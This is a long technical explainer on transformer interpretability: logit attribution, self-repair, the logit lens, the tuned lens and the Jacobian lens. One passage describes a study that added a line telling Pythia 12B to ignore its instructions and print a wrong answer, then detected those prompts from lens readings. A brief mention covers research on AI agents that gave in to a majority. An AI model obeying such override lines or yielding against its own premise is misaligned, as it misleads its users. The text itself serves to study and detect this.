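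Holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed hides components that work by changing it. GPT-2's last MLP contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average, and the model's loss rose. The same replacement had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. These neurons apparently adjust the model's confidence by making the final hidden state longer or shorter, so they receive almost no credit when a logit difference is attributed to components.

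The divisor also matters when tracking heads over training. If a head adds the same vector at two checkpoints, but the final hidden state is twice as long at the second, the head's attribution halves. Recording the divisor at each checkpoint lets the reader distinguish this effect from a change in the head.

### Where models lose the count of letters

Reading the running total before attention and before the MLP can locate a change in one block without reading any updates. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used these readings in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to investigate why language models miscount letters. Their prompts stopped just before the answer, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 prompts, with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally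 common. The base models did about as well as guessing (33%), and most of the instruction-tuned models reached only about 40%.

The hidden states still contained this information. Linear classifiers trained on the state at the word's last token recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently lower.

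Datta and colleagues then applied the lens before attention and before the MLP in every layer, and once more after the last layer. At each point they subtracted the probability of the correct answer from the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. Any growth in this gap between a layer's two readings comes from attention, and any growth between the second reading and the next one comes from the MLP. The table gives the average growth in percentage points over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong.

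| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, second-to-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The paper also reports that Qwen's last layer raises the probability of its favoured answer by about 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the 9 and 8 points here. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed much the same pattern.

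Datta and colleagues conclude that these components form "negative circuits", which suppress an answer that the model had already computed. The readings don't fully support this. They analysed only wrong answers, for which the final gap is positive by construction, so something had to increase it. The lateness of the increase is the informative result. Qwen2.5-3B also answers "1" to nearly everything. A component that pushes "1" on every prompt would count as suppressing the correct answer in this sample, although it would help whenever the correct answer was 1. Running the same measurement on correctly answered prompts would show whether the components respond to the right count or simply favour "1". The fresh divisor may also account for some of the growth, as it did for dog's falling probability in the toy model.

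Activation patching gives the suppression account some independent support. In Qwen2.5-3B, taking one late attention head's output from a prompt with the right count and inserting it into a run on an altered prompt made the result 10–15% worse, whereas doing the same with a helpful head would have improved it.

### Components that work through later layers

Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logits. A component can also affect them indirectly, by adding something to the residual stream that later heads and MLPs use. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes both.

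With the Eiffel Tower prompt, a head that adds a vector at "Tower" cannot directly affect the prediction after "of", because the final hidden state at "of" contains only updates made at "of". The vector can affect that prediction only through a later attention head. Early layers also act mainly indirectly, even at the last position. McGrath and colleagues tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts and found that early layers had almost no direct effect, although ablating them had large total effects. They point out that interpreting a layer by unembedding its output, as Geva and colleagues did, assumes that only the direct effect matters.

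Gema and colleagues show that attribution can still find important heads. They looked for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the question must be answered from a passage's meaning and not by copying its words. They scored each head by its direct contribution to the answer's logit from the relevant passage, minus its contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. To test the scores, they disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their queries, which determine where a head attends, with average ones. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 0.40 to zero. ROUGE-L fell only to 0.29 when they chose the 50 heads by the best earlier method, which uses attention weights, and stayed close to 0.40 when they chose them at random. With the highest-scoring heads disabled, the model could still do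 simple arithmetic and recall well-known facts.

Gema and colleagues then patched heads one at a time, and the agreement largely disappeared. The top ten heads by attribution and the top ten by activation patching shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In the Gemma model, several heads in the first layer scored high on attribution but not on patching. Gema and colleagues suggest that later layers may cancel what those heads add, or that other heads may make up for the loss of any single one, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations. They read their list as a group of heads that matter together, and the ablations support no stronger claim.

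A low attribution is therefore no evidence that a component is unimportant. Activation patching is the right check because it also measures the component's effects through later layers. It requires one extra run per head and prompt, which for these models took roughly a hundred times as much compute as attribution. When patching finds an effect that attribution missed, path patching can show which later component passes it on.

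### Erased contributions

Attribution also assumes that whatever a component adds remains until the end. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some of these additions are erased, and Janiak and colleagues followed up with a clear case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer research model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

Janiak and colleagues measured how much of an update b is present in a vector a with the projection ratio (a · b) / |b|², which is 1 when b is fully present and 0 when it is absent. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after attention in the third. Six of the eight heads in the third layer added vectors pointing the opposite way, and together they removed about 90% of the first-layer head's output. To test whether the six heads were responding to that output, the researchers hid it from them, and the ratio stayed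 at 0.91.

In such a case, attribution assigns a large contribution to the first head and a large contribution of the opposite sign to the erasing heads. The total is still right, but a list of the most important components would have entries at the top that mostly cancel each other. Over 30 text samples, the erasing heads removed about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution on average.

Janiak and colleagues built prompts to show how misleading this can be. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the first-layer head appears to push the prediction towards "bottom" over "top". They replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its attribution hardly changed. The head was adding a vector that happened to align with "bottom" regardless of the text. On the same prompts, the attributions of the other heads that scored highly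 changed a lot when their input was replaced.

That experiment is a good check because a head that uses the prompt to support an answer should stop doing so when it no longer has access to the prompt. Janiak and colleagues also recommend activation patching and averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that accidental alignments cancel. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model. McGrath and colleagues saw a related pattern in the far larger Chinchilla model, where late MLPs often lowered the score of the most likely token, but lowered it less when an earlier attention layer stopped raising it.

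### Compensation after an ablation

A researcher who doubts an attribution might remove the component (ablation) and see whether the output changes, but this test can fail even when the attribution was right. McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablation had a smaller effect than attribution suggested, even though ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

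When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs also lowered the answer's logit by less than before. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored most of the lost logit. Earlier work had suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

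Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and looked for compensation. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct contribution that doesn't show up as a drop in the logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it varied so much between tokens that no single percentage described a head well, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

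Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from a later component. In Pythia-1B, a parallel model, only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after the last layer's heads, yet ablating some of those heads had less effect than their attributions implied. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the final hidden state, so the normalisation's divisor shrinks and the remaining logits grow. This is why dog lost 0.54 instead of 0.78 when we removed attention in the toy model. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the divisor offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this figure as only a rough indication. They advise keeping the divisor fixed during an ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*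 (2025) holds the divisor constant for the same reason when it uses gradients to estimate importance.

Erasure accounts for another part of the repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the last MLP that behave this way. A few of them did much of the repair on any given token, but different neurons did it on different prompts.

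Finally, some heads do little until others are removed. The best-known examples are in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where three attention heads copy "Mary" to the end. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the logit difference between the two names is normally 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads take over. Attribution on the intact model credits the three main heads but misses most of what the backups can do, while ablation makes the main heads look dispensable.

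The remedy is to measure each component's importance with the main heads present and again with them removed, and to look for components whose importance grows. Gong and colleagues rank heads by the growth in their ablation effect. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that the removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage the removal does. Comparing each head's direct attribution before and after the removal scored higher still, at 97%. But this method requires knowing both names in advance, and its score is partly circular because researchers had originally identified the backup heads in much the same way.

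## Why intermediate layers are misread, and how the tuned lens corrects them

The plain logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, where nostalgebraist first tried it, but it fails on several models released in the next two years. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the lens recovered nothing useful from GPT-Neo, an early open imitation of GPT-3. The proposed fix was to send each hidden state through the model's last layer before the output layer, so the reading includes one of the later updates. Belrose and colleagues found that this helped only partly. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the top tokens make no sense before layer 21 of 32.

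The logit lens fails in another way on BLOOM and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half their layers, the top token is often the input token instead of a plausible continuation. After "in the city of", for example, the top token would be "of", which doesn't show what the model will predict.

In all these cases, the lens feeds the output layer a vector unlike those it normally receives. This mismatch can arise in several ways.

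### Updates with a non-zero average

The logit lens sets the later layers' updates to zero, which can bias its readings when the average update over many prompts is not zero. Later layers may add nearly the same vector on every prompt, and the model can come to depend on this constant, which the lens leaves out.

Suppose the toy model's hidden state after some layer is (−2, −3) on one prompt and (−3, −2) on another, and the remaining layers always add (4, 4). The final states are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the model predicts cat on the first prompt and dog on the second. The logit lens, applied to the earlier states, gives car a probability of 90% on both prompts. Adding (4, 4) to each state before applying the lens would correct both readings.

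Belrose and colleagues infer this problem from the formula and don't measure how much of the lens's error it explains. Constants may matter in real models such as GPT-Neo, whose token embeddings all share a large constant offset. Aryaman Arora pointed out in a comment on the Alignment Forum that the later layers have to account for this offset. If it stays in the residual stream until late in the network, it distorts every earlier reading in the same way.

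### Representational drift

Different layers can also represent the same information in different forms, which is called representational drift. According to the documentation for Tuned Lens, Belrose and colleagues' software library, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers. The 180-degree rotation in the earlier toy example is an extreme case.

Belrose and colleagues measured drift in Pythia 12B by computing a covariance matrix for each layer. This matrix records how each pair of the hidden state's 5,120 entries varies together across a large sample of text. They compared the matrices with cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size. Neighbouring layers had similar matrices, and layers further apart had less similar ones. The final layer's matrix often differed sharply from the ones just before it, so even a late hidden state may not have the form that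 the unembedding matrix was trained to decode.

This evidence is indirect. Two layers can have different covariance matrices because they encode the same information differently or because they contain different information, and only the first counts as drift here.

### A few very large dimensions

Hidden states often contain a few entries that vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such entries appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance matrix. The smooth drift described above became visible only after Belrose and colleagues removed these two entries.

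Large entries in a hidden state can distort a reading in two ways. Suppose the toy hidden state (1, 2) has a third entry of 100. If no token's unembedding vector uses that entry, it only raises the normalisation's divisor to 58, which leaves each token with about a third of the probability. If cat's vector has a 1 for that entry, cat gets 74% of the probability almost regardless of the other two entries. The full model avoids both problems if a later layer cancels the large entry, but the lens reads the state before that happens.

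Belrose and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing a single outlier dimension can badly damage a model. They infer that a reading may look much worse than it should if the lens depends on an outlier that is present at some layers but not others. They didn't test how often this happens.

The final normalisation scales each entry by a learned multiplier, so an entry's size is also a poor guide to its effect on the logits. *an exploration of the j lens*, a LessWrong post, found that the multipliers in Google's Gemma-4 shrink some directions about 30 times more than others. A huge entry with a tiny multiplier hardly affects the logits directly, but it still flattens the reading because it increases the divisor, which the normalisation computes before applying the multipliers.

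### Bias toward certain tokens

The lens can be wrong about individual sentences and still be right on average. To test whether it is, Belrose and colleagues computed each vocabulary token's mean probability over a large text sample, once from the lens at a given layer and once from the model's final output. They call the lens unbiased if the two means agree for every token, and measure any disagreement as the KL divergence between the two sets of means.

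For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept in the lens. This means the lens gives tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by the model's own output. For comparison, the bias of Pythia 160M's final output relative to Pythia 12B's is 0.0068 bits, or about half a percent. This is a strict comparison because both Pythia models learned to predict the same text, so they should agree on how common each token is. Training never pushed the lens readings of middle layers to match those frequencies.

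Belrose and colleagues object to treating successive readings as the beliefs of a rational agent, because this bias makes the changes between readings predictable, and a rational agent would already have corrected a predictable error. Suppose the final output gives "the" an average probability of 5%, and the reading at layer 10 gives it 0.1%. An agent that believed the layer-10 reading would be willing to sell, for a tenth of a cent, a ticket that pays a dollar if the next token is "the". Someone who knew about the bias could buy a ticket at every position and make an average of almost five cents on each, without looking at the text.

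This bet would fail against an unbiased lens, but the lens's readings could still move predictably. For example, it might give "the" too much probability after verbs and too little after prepositions, so that the errors cancel on average. Someone who looked at the previous word could then win the bet again.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned correction before the normalisation:

tuned lens(l) = W_U · norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)).

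The vector b(l) adds the average of the missing updates. The square matrix A(l) undoes rotation and stretching and can shrink outlier dimensions. In the toy examples, b = (4, 4) restores the missing constant, and a matrix that multiplies everything by −1 undoes the rotation. Belrose and colleagues call each pair of A and b a translator and train one per layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

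Training minimises the average KL divergence of the tuned lens's reading from the model's final output, so the translators learn to reproduce that output, including its mistakes. Belrose and colleagues preferred this to training on the actual next tokens, which would reward a translator for learning things about language that the model hasn't learned.

Each translator starts with A as the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, so training begins from the plain lens. Training runs for 250 steps of gradient descent with momentum, each on 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens in total. The learning rate starts at 1.0 (0.25 if the lens keeps the model's last layer) and falls linearly, and the weight decay is 0.001. The text comes from the model's own validation data where that is public, and otherwise usually from the validation set of the Pile, a large public text collection.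 Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

All layers share the model's own unembedding matrix. Learning a new one for each layer of Pythia 12B would mean training about 256 million entries per layer, compared with about 26 million for the matrix A. Belrose and colleagues found that it also took considerably more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

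"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measures the improvement mainly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a predictor is about the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the plain lens across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between models. In BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens was better both with and without the model's last layer in the lens. Its bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B was also much lower. On the example where the plain lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, the tuned lens produced plausible words much earlier.

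Belrose and colleagues also measured drift by applying each layer's translator to the other layers of Pythia 12B and recording how much the prediction error rose. The rise was usually small between neighbouring layers and larger where the covariance matrices were less alike (rank correlation −0.78). Translators transferred worse from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction. These results make it more likely that the covariance comparison had picked up real changes in encoding, because a translator's error rises when another layer needs a different correction.

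One application shows that the tuned readings carry information that the plain ones miss. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added line telling the model to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each answer at every layer and trained an anomaly detector on the records from normal prompts. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one such detector ranked a random prompt with the added line as more suspicious than a random normal one essentially every time with the tuned lens, and 61% of the time with the plain lens. The task doesn't require a lens, however, since a standard method that checks the hidden state at a single middle layer also scored 100% on BoolQ and beat the tuned lens on two of the other tasks.

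### Answers that appear too early

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so its translators can learn anything that helps with that, not only how to undo a change of encoding. This problem is clearest at the lowest layer, where a tuned lens on the token embedding does almost the same calculation as Elhage and colleagues' zero-layer transformer, with a translator added between the embedding and unembedding. After "Barack", it can display "Obama" before the model has run a single layer, because the translator itself has learned the association.

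Training on the model's output removes the translator's incentive to learn what the model hasn't learned, but the translator at layer 3 may still perform a step that the model performs at layer 20. The library's documentation describes the reading as the best prediction that can be made from the intermediate representation. That is fair if we add that the map must be affine, but the model may not have made this prediction yet at that layer.

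The problem is worse for intermediate results. Suppose a model has to recall the numbers 7 and 5 and add them. A translator's training error falls when it turns any trace of the 7 into a prediction of the model's output, but not when it displays the 7. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studies sums of this kind, in which models have to recall facts and add them while processing a row of meaningless dots. It uses the plain lens because it argues that a tuned lens is biased toward the eventual output and away from the hidden values.

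Evidence also suggests that the tuned lens doesn't simply copy the model's final answer. An earlier study applied the plain lens to prompts containing wrongly answered examples and found that readings from earlier layers were often more accurate than the final output. The plain lens worked too poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo to repeat the experiment there. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. The translators had been trained to match the final output on ordinary text, yet on these prompts their early-layer readings were more accurate than that output. Causal tests by Belrose and colleagues also suggest that the tuned lens relies on much the same features as the model.

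A useful control would be to train a translator on the token embeddings alone and credit a later layer only with predictions that this translator can't make. Layer 3 would then get no credit for predicting "Obama" after "Barack", but it would get credit for a prediction that depends on a word ten positions earlier, since the current token's embedding contains no information about that word. The control would remove only the simplest associations, and it couldn't rule out that a translator at layer 10 combines two pieces of information before the model does.

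The reading also depends on the text used to train the translator. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese give words in different languages for the same hidden state. It then splits the unembedding matrix into recurring features, using only the weights, and finds that the same feature dominates under both lenses on 77 of 80 prompts. So the content of those readings seems to come from the model and the language from the lens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) follows Belrose and colleagues' recipe, including the hyperparameters, but applies the lenses to models that answer questions about images. The translators were trained on the Pile, which contains no images, so their training did not include the kind of input the experiment studied.

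These doubts affect how to interpret sudden changes between layers. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets, and described its readings as what the model "believes" after each layer. The probability of the final answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers settled later in 97% of the comparisons, but the correlations were mostly weak. Kim and colleagues conclude that models decide at certain layers largely regardless of how uncertain they are. However, their plots would look much the same if those layers were only the first from which an affine map could extract the answer letter. To separate the two explanations, one could copy hidden states from just before and just after the jump into another prompt and see when the answer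 starts to carry over.

### Common words in the early layers

The choice of lens can reverse a finding. When Gupta and colleagues read the early layers of Pythia-6.9B with the tuned lens, the ten most common tokens dominated the top predictions. With the plain lens, those tokens were a minority, and most top predictions came from outside the thousand most common tokens. They attribute the plain lens's result to its failure to decode early layers. An almost random reading would usually land outside the top thousand, because tens of thousands of tokens lie there.

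They then checked whether the tuned lens had created the preference for common words. First they compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in the final output. The two matched closely, while the plain lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. But this check can't rule out that the tuned lens created the preference. A translator that extracted no information from the hidden state would do best by giving every token its average probability, so it would pass the check perfectly while always ranking the most common token first.

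In a more demanding check, they retrained the lens after reducing the weight of "the" in the training objective by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a much rarer word. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, so it is unlikely to rank this high merely because it dominates the training objective. However, the test changed the weight of only one token, and all tokens share the same translator. If the translator had learned to move uninformative vectors towards common words in general, it could still have moved them towards "the".

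Gupta and colleagues also point out that the objective is the same at every layer, yet common words dominate only the early readings. The early hidden states must therefore differ from the later ones in a way the lens detects. The simplest explanation is that the early states contain less information about the next token, or at least less that an affine map can extract. The retraining provides little support for the stronger claim that the model itself is guessing.

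The distinction matters for another of their results. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. They conclude that easy words need fewer layers. But if early readings show "the" by default, they will match the final output whenever that output is "the", even if the model has not yet computed anything about the sentence. They also measured the last time a word enters the top ranks, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a correct default can stay in the top ranks throughout. It would help to know how often layer 5 ranks "the" first when the final output is something else. If it does so nearly as often, the early match is weak evidence that the model has used the sentence to predict the word by that layer.

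### Experiments that swapped the lenses

In some recent experiments, the choice of lens made little difference. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether explanations of one language model hold for another. They deleted single sentences from BoolQ prompts, measured how much each deletion changed the preference for "true" over "false", and correlated these changes between models, layer by layer. With the plain lens, the correlation was very weak in the first 55% of the models' depth (r² below about 0.08), then rose sharply, with r² reaching 0.40 at the output.

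Chlenski and colleagues replaced the plain lens with tuned lenses trained on separate BoolQ prompts and found no significant effect on their results. They call this check exploratory. It used 100 prompts, one random seed and a small selection of layers, and the amount of training differed between models. Their measure is also insensitive to some of the errors that a tuned lens corrects. A constant bias toward "true" largely cancels in the difference between the readings before and after a deletion, and a correlation stays the same if all the values from one model double.

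*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares the lenses on an even simpler question, whether a reading at a given step of a model's written reasoning favours the correct answer. The two lenses agreed at least 99.2% of the time in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The paper takes this as confirmation that the plain lens introduces no systematic bias into its results. But it trained the affine maps on only 30 examples, far too few to determine the millions of numbers in each map. If the maps also started from the identity, as in the original recipe, they may have stayed so close to it that the two lenses were almost guaranteed to agree.

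The same paper also compared the plain lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model describe it in words. At mid-depth layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of reasoning steps. In the other 24.4%, Patchscopes recovered the correct answer and the plain lens did not. So two affine readings can agree almost perfectly and still miss the same information.

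In both cases where swapping the lens changed little, researchers had measured a preference between two possible answers. Gupta and colleagues looked at which of tens of thousands of tokens ranked first, and their result depended on which lens they used. When only the plain lens is available, the logit difference between two tokens is probably the safer measure, because any bias the two tokens share cancels out.

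### Which current models the plain lens can read

There is little evidence on newer models, and the results depend heavily on the measure. Chlenski and colleagues applied the plain lens to instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and to Llama-3.1-8B. In all of them, the full distribution came within 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) of the final output only in the last one to three layers, so by that measure the lens reads these models badly. But the "true" minus "false" preference began to separate prompts with different correct answers in the second half of the network, most cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

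The last layers may really change the distribution enough to explain the late convergence, so it isn't necessarily an error in the lens. Finding out would require checking whether a tuned lens gets close to the final output at an earlier layer. Chlenski and colleagues also warn against interpreting the reading before the first layer. Chat models make their prediction at a fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn, so this reading reflects only the marker's embedding, not the question.

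*Silent Dissent* (2026) covers more recent models and a harder task. It studies AI agents that gave in to a majority, and looks in their hidden states for an entity connected with the premise they started from. It compares the plain lens with the Jacobian lens, which the next section explains, by how far each ranks the entity above a control. The plain lens did worse in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, about equally well in Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly better in Gemma. In Gemma, however, the entity mostly ranked outside the top 100 tokens, so it would usually not appear in a short list of top tokens.

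The two Qwen models come from successive versions of the same family but gave different results, which suggests that a result for one model is weak evidence about others in its family. *Steering off Course* (2025) found a similar problem with DoLa, a method that compares token probabilities from different layers to bring out factual answers. DoLa assumes that these probabilities change with depth in a characteristic way, but the pattern differed between models, which limited how well the method worked on models its developers hadn't tested.

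## The Jacobian lens: reading a layer by its effect on later output

A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it can display an answer before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens also multiplies a layer's hidden state by a matrix specific to that layer before applying the output layer, but this matrix comes from measuring how the later layers respond to small changes in the hidden state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the method and tested it mainly on one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

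### From a nudge to a matrix

Suppose we add a tiny amount to one entry of a hidden state, run the remaining layers, and record how much each entry of the final hidden state changes. Dividing these changes by the amount added gives one column of a square matrix called the Jacobian, and repeating this for every entry gives the other columns. Multiplying the Jacobian by a change in the hidden state gives a first-order prediction of the resulting change in the final hidden state, which is accurate for small changes but can fail for large ones.

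In the earlier toy vocabulary, the unembedding vectors are cat (1, 0), dog (0, 1) and car (−1, −1). If the later layers rotate every hidden state by 90 degrees, (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). Increasing the first entry of (1, 0) by 0.01 moves the final state from (0, 1) to (0, 1.01), and dividing that change by 0.01 gives the first column of the Jacobian, (0, 1). Increasing the second entry by 0.01 instead moves the final state to (−0.01, 1), so the second column is (−1, 0). Multiplying this matrix by the hidden state (1, 0) gives (0, 1), so the Jacobian lens reads the state as dog, while the logit lens reads it as cat.

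| Lens | Vector it decodes | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 0) | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Jacobian lens | (0, 1) | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

The full model predicts dog, so the Jacobian lens is right here.

In a real model the Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, and a nudge at one token position also reaches later positions through attention. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of this:

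J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards

Jacobian lens(l) = W_U · norm(J(l) · h(l)).

The fraction in the first line is the Jacobian of the response at position t′ to a small change at position t. The prompts are 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles pretraining data. A token scores high if the hidden state, on average across contexts, pushes the model towards producing that token now or later.

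Setting J(l) to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. A model would have this Jacobian if its later updates didn't depend on the hidden state, because a small change to the hidden state would then pass along the residual stream unchanged. The Jacobian lens therefore can't fix every fault of the logit lens. In the earlier example, the later layers add (4, 4) on every prompt. Because that constant doesn't depend on the hidden state, J(l) is the identity and the Jacobian lens still gives "car" both times.

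In practice, researchers get the same numbers from backpropagation, the algorithm that training uses to work out how the loss depends on each weight, instead of nudging the entries one at a time. This takes one backward pass per entry of the final hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues measure the response at the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens to the readings.

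*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection of lenses for an open research model, documents two easy mistakes. One is capturing the hidden state that enters a layer instead of the one that leaves it. This gives the neighbouring layer's matrix, which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct one, so the difference can be mistaken for noise. The other is including the last position of each prompt. That position has no later positions to influence, so it contributes a matrix close to the identity and makes the result more like the logit lens.

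### Why average over unrelated text

A Jacobian from a single prompt includes the reasoning the model does on that prompt. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening "spider" in the middle layers should raise the score of "8", so the Jacobian could translate a spider vector into "8". Most text about spiders doesn't involve counting their legs, so averaging Jacobians over ordinary text should leave mainly the link between the vector and the word "spider".

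Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, altered the gradient computation so that the Jacobian for a single prompt reproduces the model's prediction almost exactly, in models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. This Jacobian can help explain that prediction, but it can't serve as a fixed dictionary for a layer because each prompt needs a new one.

Averaging the Jacobians also loses information. If the toy model's later layers rotated vectors 90 degrees one way on half the prompts and 90 degrees the other way on the rest, the average Jacobian would be zero. The lens would then show nothing, even though each prompt's Jacobian would be exact.

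Neel Nanda, who co-authored the patching and self-repair papers discussed earlier, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives another reason why Jacobians should work better than regression. A regression from hidden states to final states learns what usually follows when the model represents "basketball", including related ideas that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures what a slightly stronger basketball vector would make the model say, and Nanda argues that a change this small doesn't trigger further processing. The spider prompt suggests that this is only part of the explanation. If the model is already turning "spider" into "8", even a tiny change passes through that step, and the averaging is needed to dilute its effect.

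### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt where the model has to compute a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, including two-step factual questions, arithmetic, and rhymes that the model plans before writing the line. On one two-step prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

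The researchers counted a concept as found if it was among the top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and word associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on the associations and the rhymes. Those readings came from positions where the next token was a full stop or a line break, and a lens trained on the output would be expected to show that token.

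This test suits the Jacobian lens because it scores lenses on finding concepts that differ from the output. When Gurnee and colleagues measured agreement with the model's own next-token distribution, the ranking reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens at most depths. A falling KL divergence under the Jacobian lens is therefore a poor measure of when a prediction forms, and the lens is better suited to finding the intermediate steps that lead to the prediction.

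Most of the Jacobian lens's improvement over the logit lens came from including effects at later token positions, which suggests that correcting representational drift is not the main reason for its better scores. Nanda points to a result in the paper's appendix, where a version of the lens that counts only the effect at the same position did only slightly better than the logit lens. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to follow "Michael Jordan" immediately but may well appear a few words later, and only a lens that includes later positions can measure the hidden state's effect on that later word.

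The scoring may also understate the benefit of correcting drift, because it gives the same credit for finding a concept at any layer. A concept that appears in a middle layer often stays until the late layers, where the logit lens can detect it too. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at individual readings, they found that the same-position version worked better than the logit lens in earlier layers. Measuring how early each lens detects a concept would test this advantage more directly.

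The comparison also showed that the tuned lens's matrix A is practically the identity in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Without the vector b, its readings there are almost the same as the logit lens's. Its better predictions in those layers come from b, which is the same for every prompt. This strengthens the doubt about the common words that Gupta and colleagues found in early layers, because a constant is enough to put "the" at the top. However, they studied other models, so someone would have to repeat the measurement on those models.

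### Swapping spider for ant

A lens can display a concept that the model doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the displayed concepts by swapping concepts inside it. Each token has a lens vector at each layer, the direction the lens uses to score that token. In the rotated toy model, dog's lens vector is (1, 0), the vector that the plain lens assigns to cat.

To swap two concepts, the researchers write part of the hidden state as a combination of the concepts' lens vectors, say 3 · spider + 0.5 · ant, and replace it with 0.5 · spider + 3 · ant. The rest of the hidden state, which is at right angles to both vectors, stays the same. They make this swap at every token position and let the model continue. On the web-spinning prompt, this changed the answer from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

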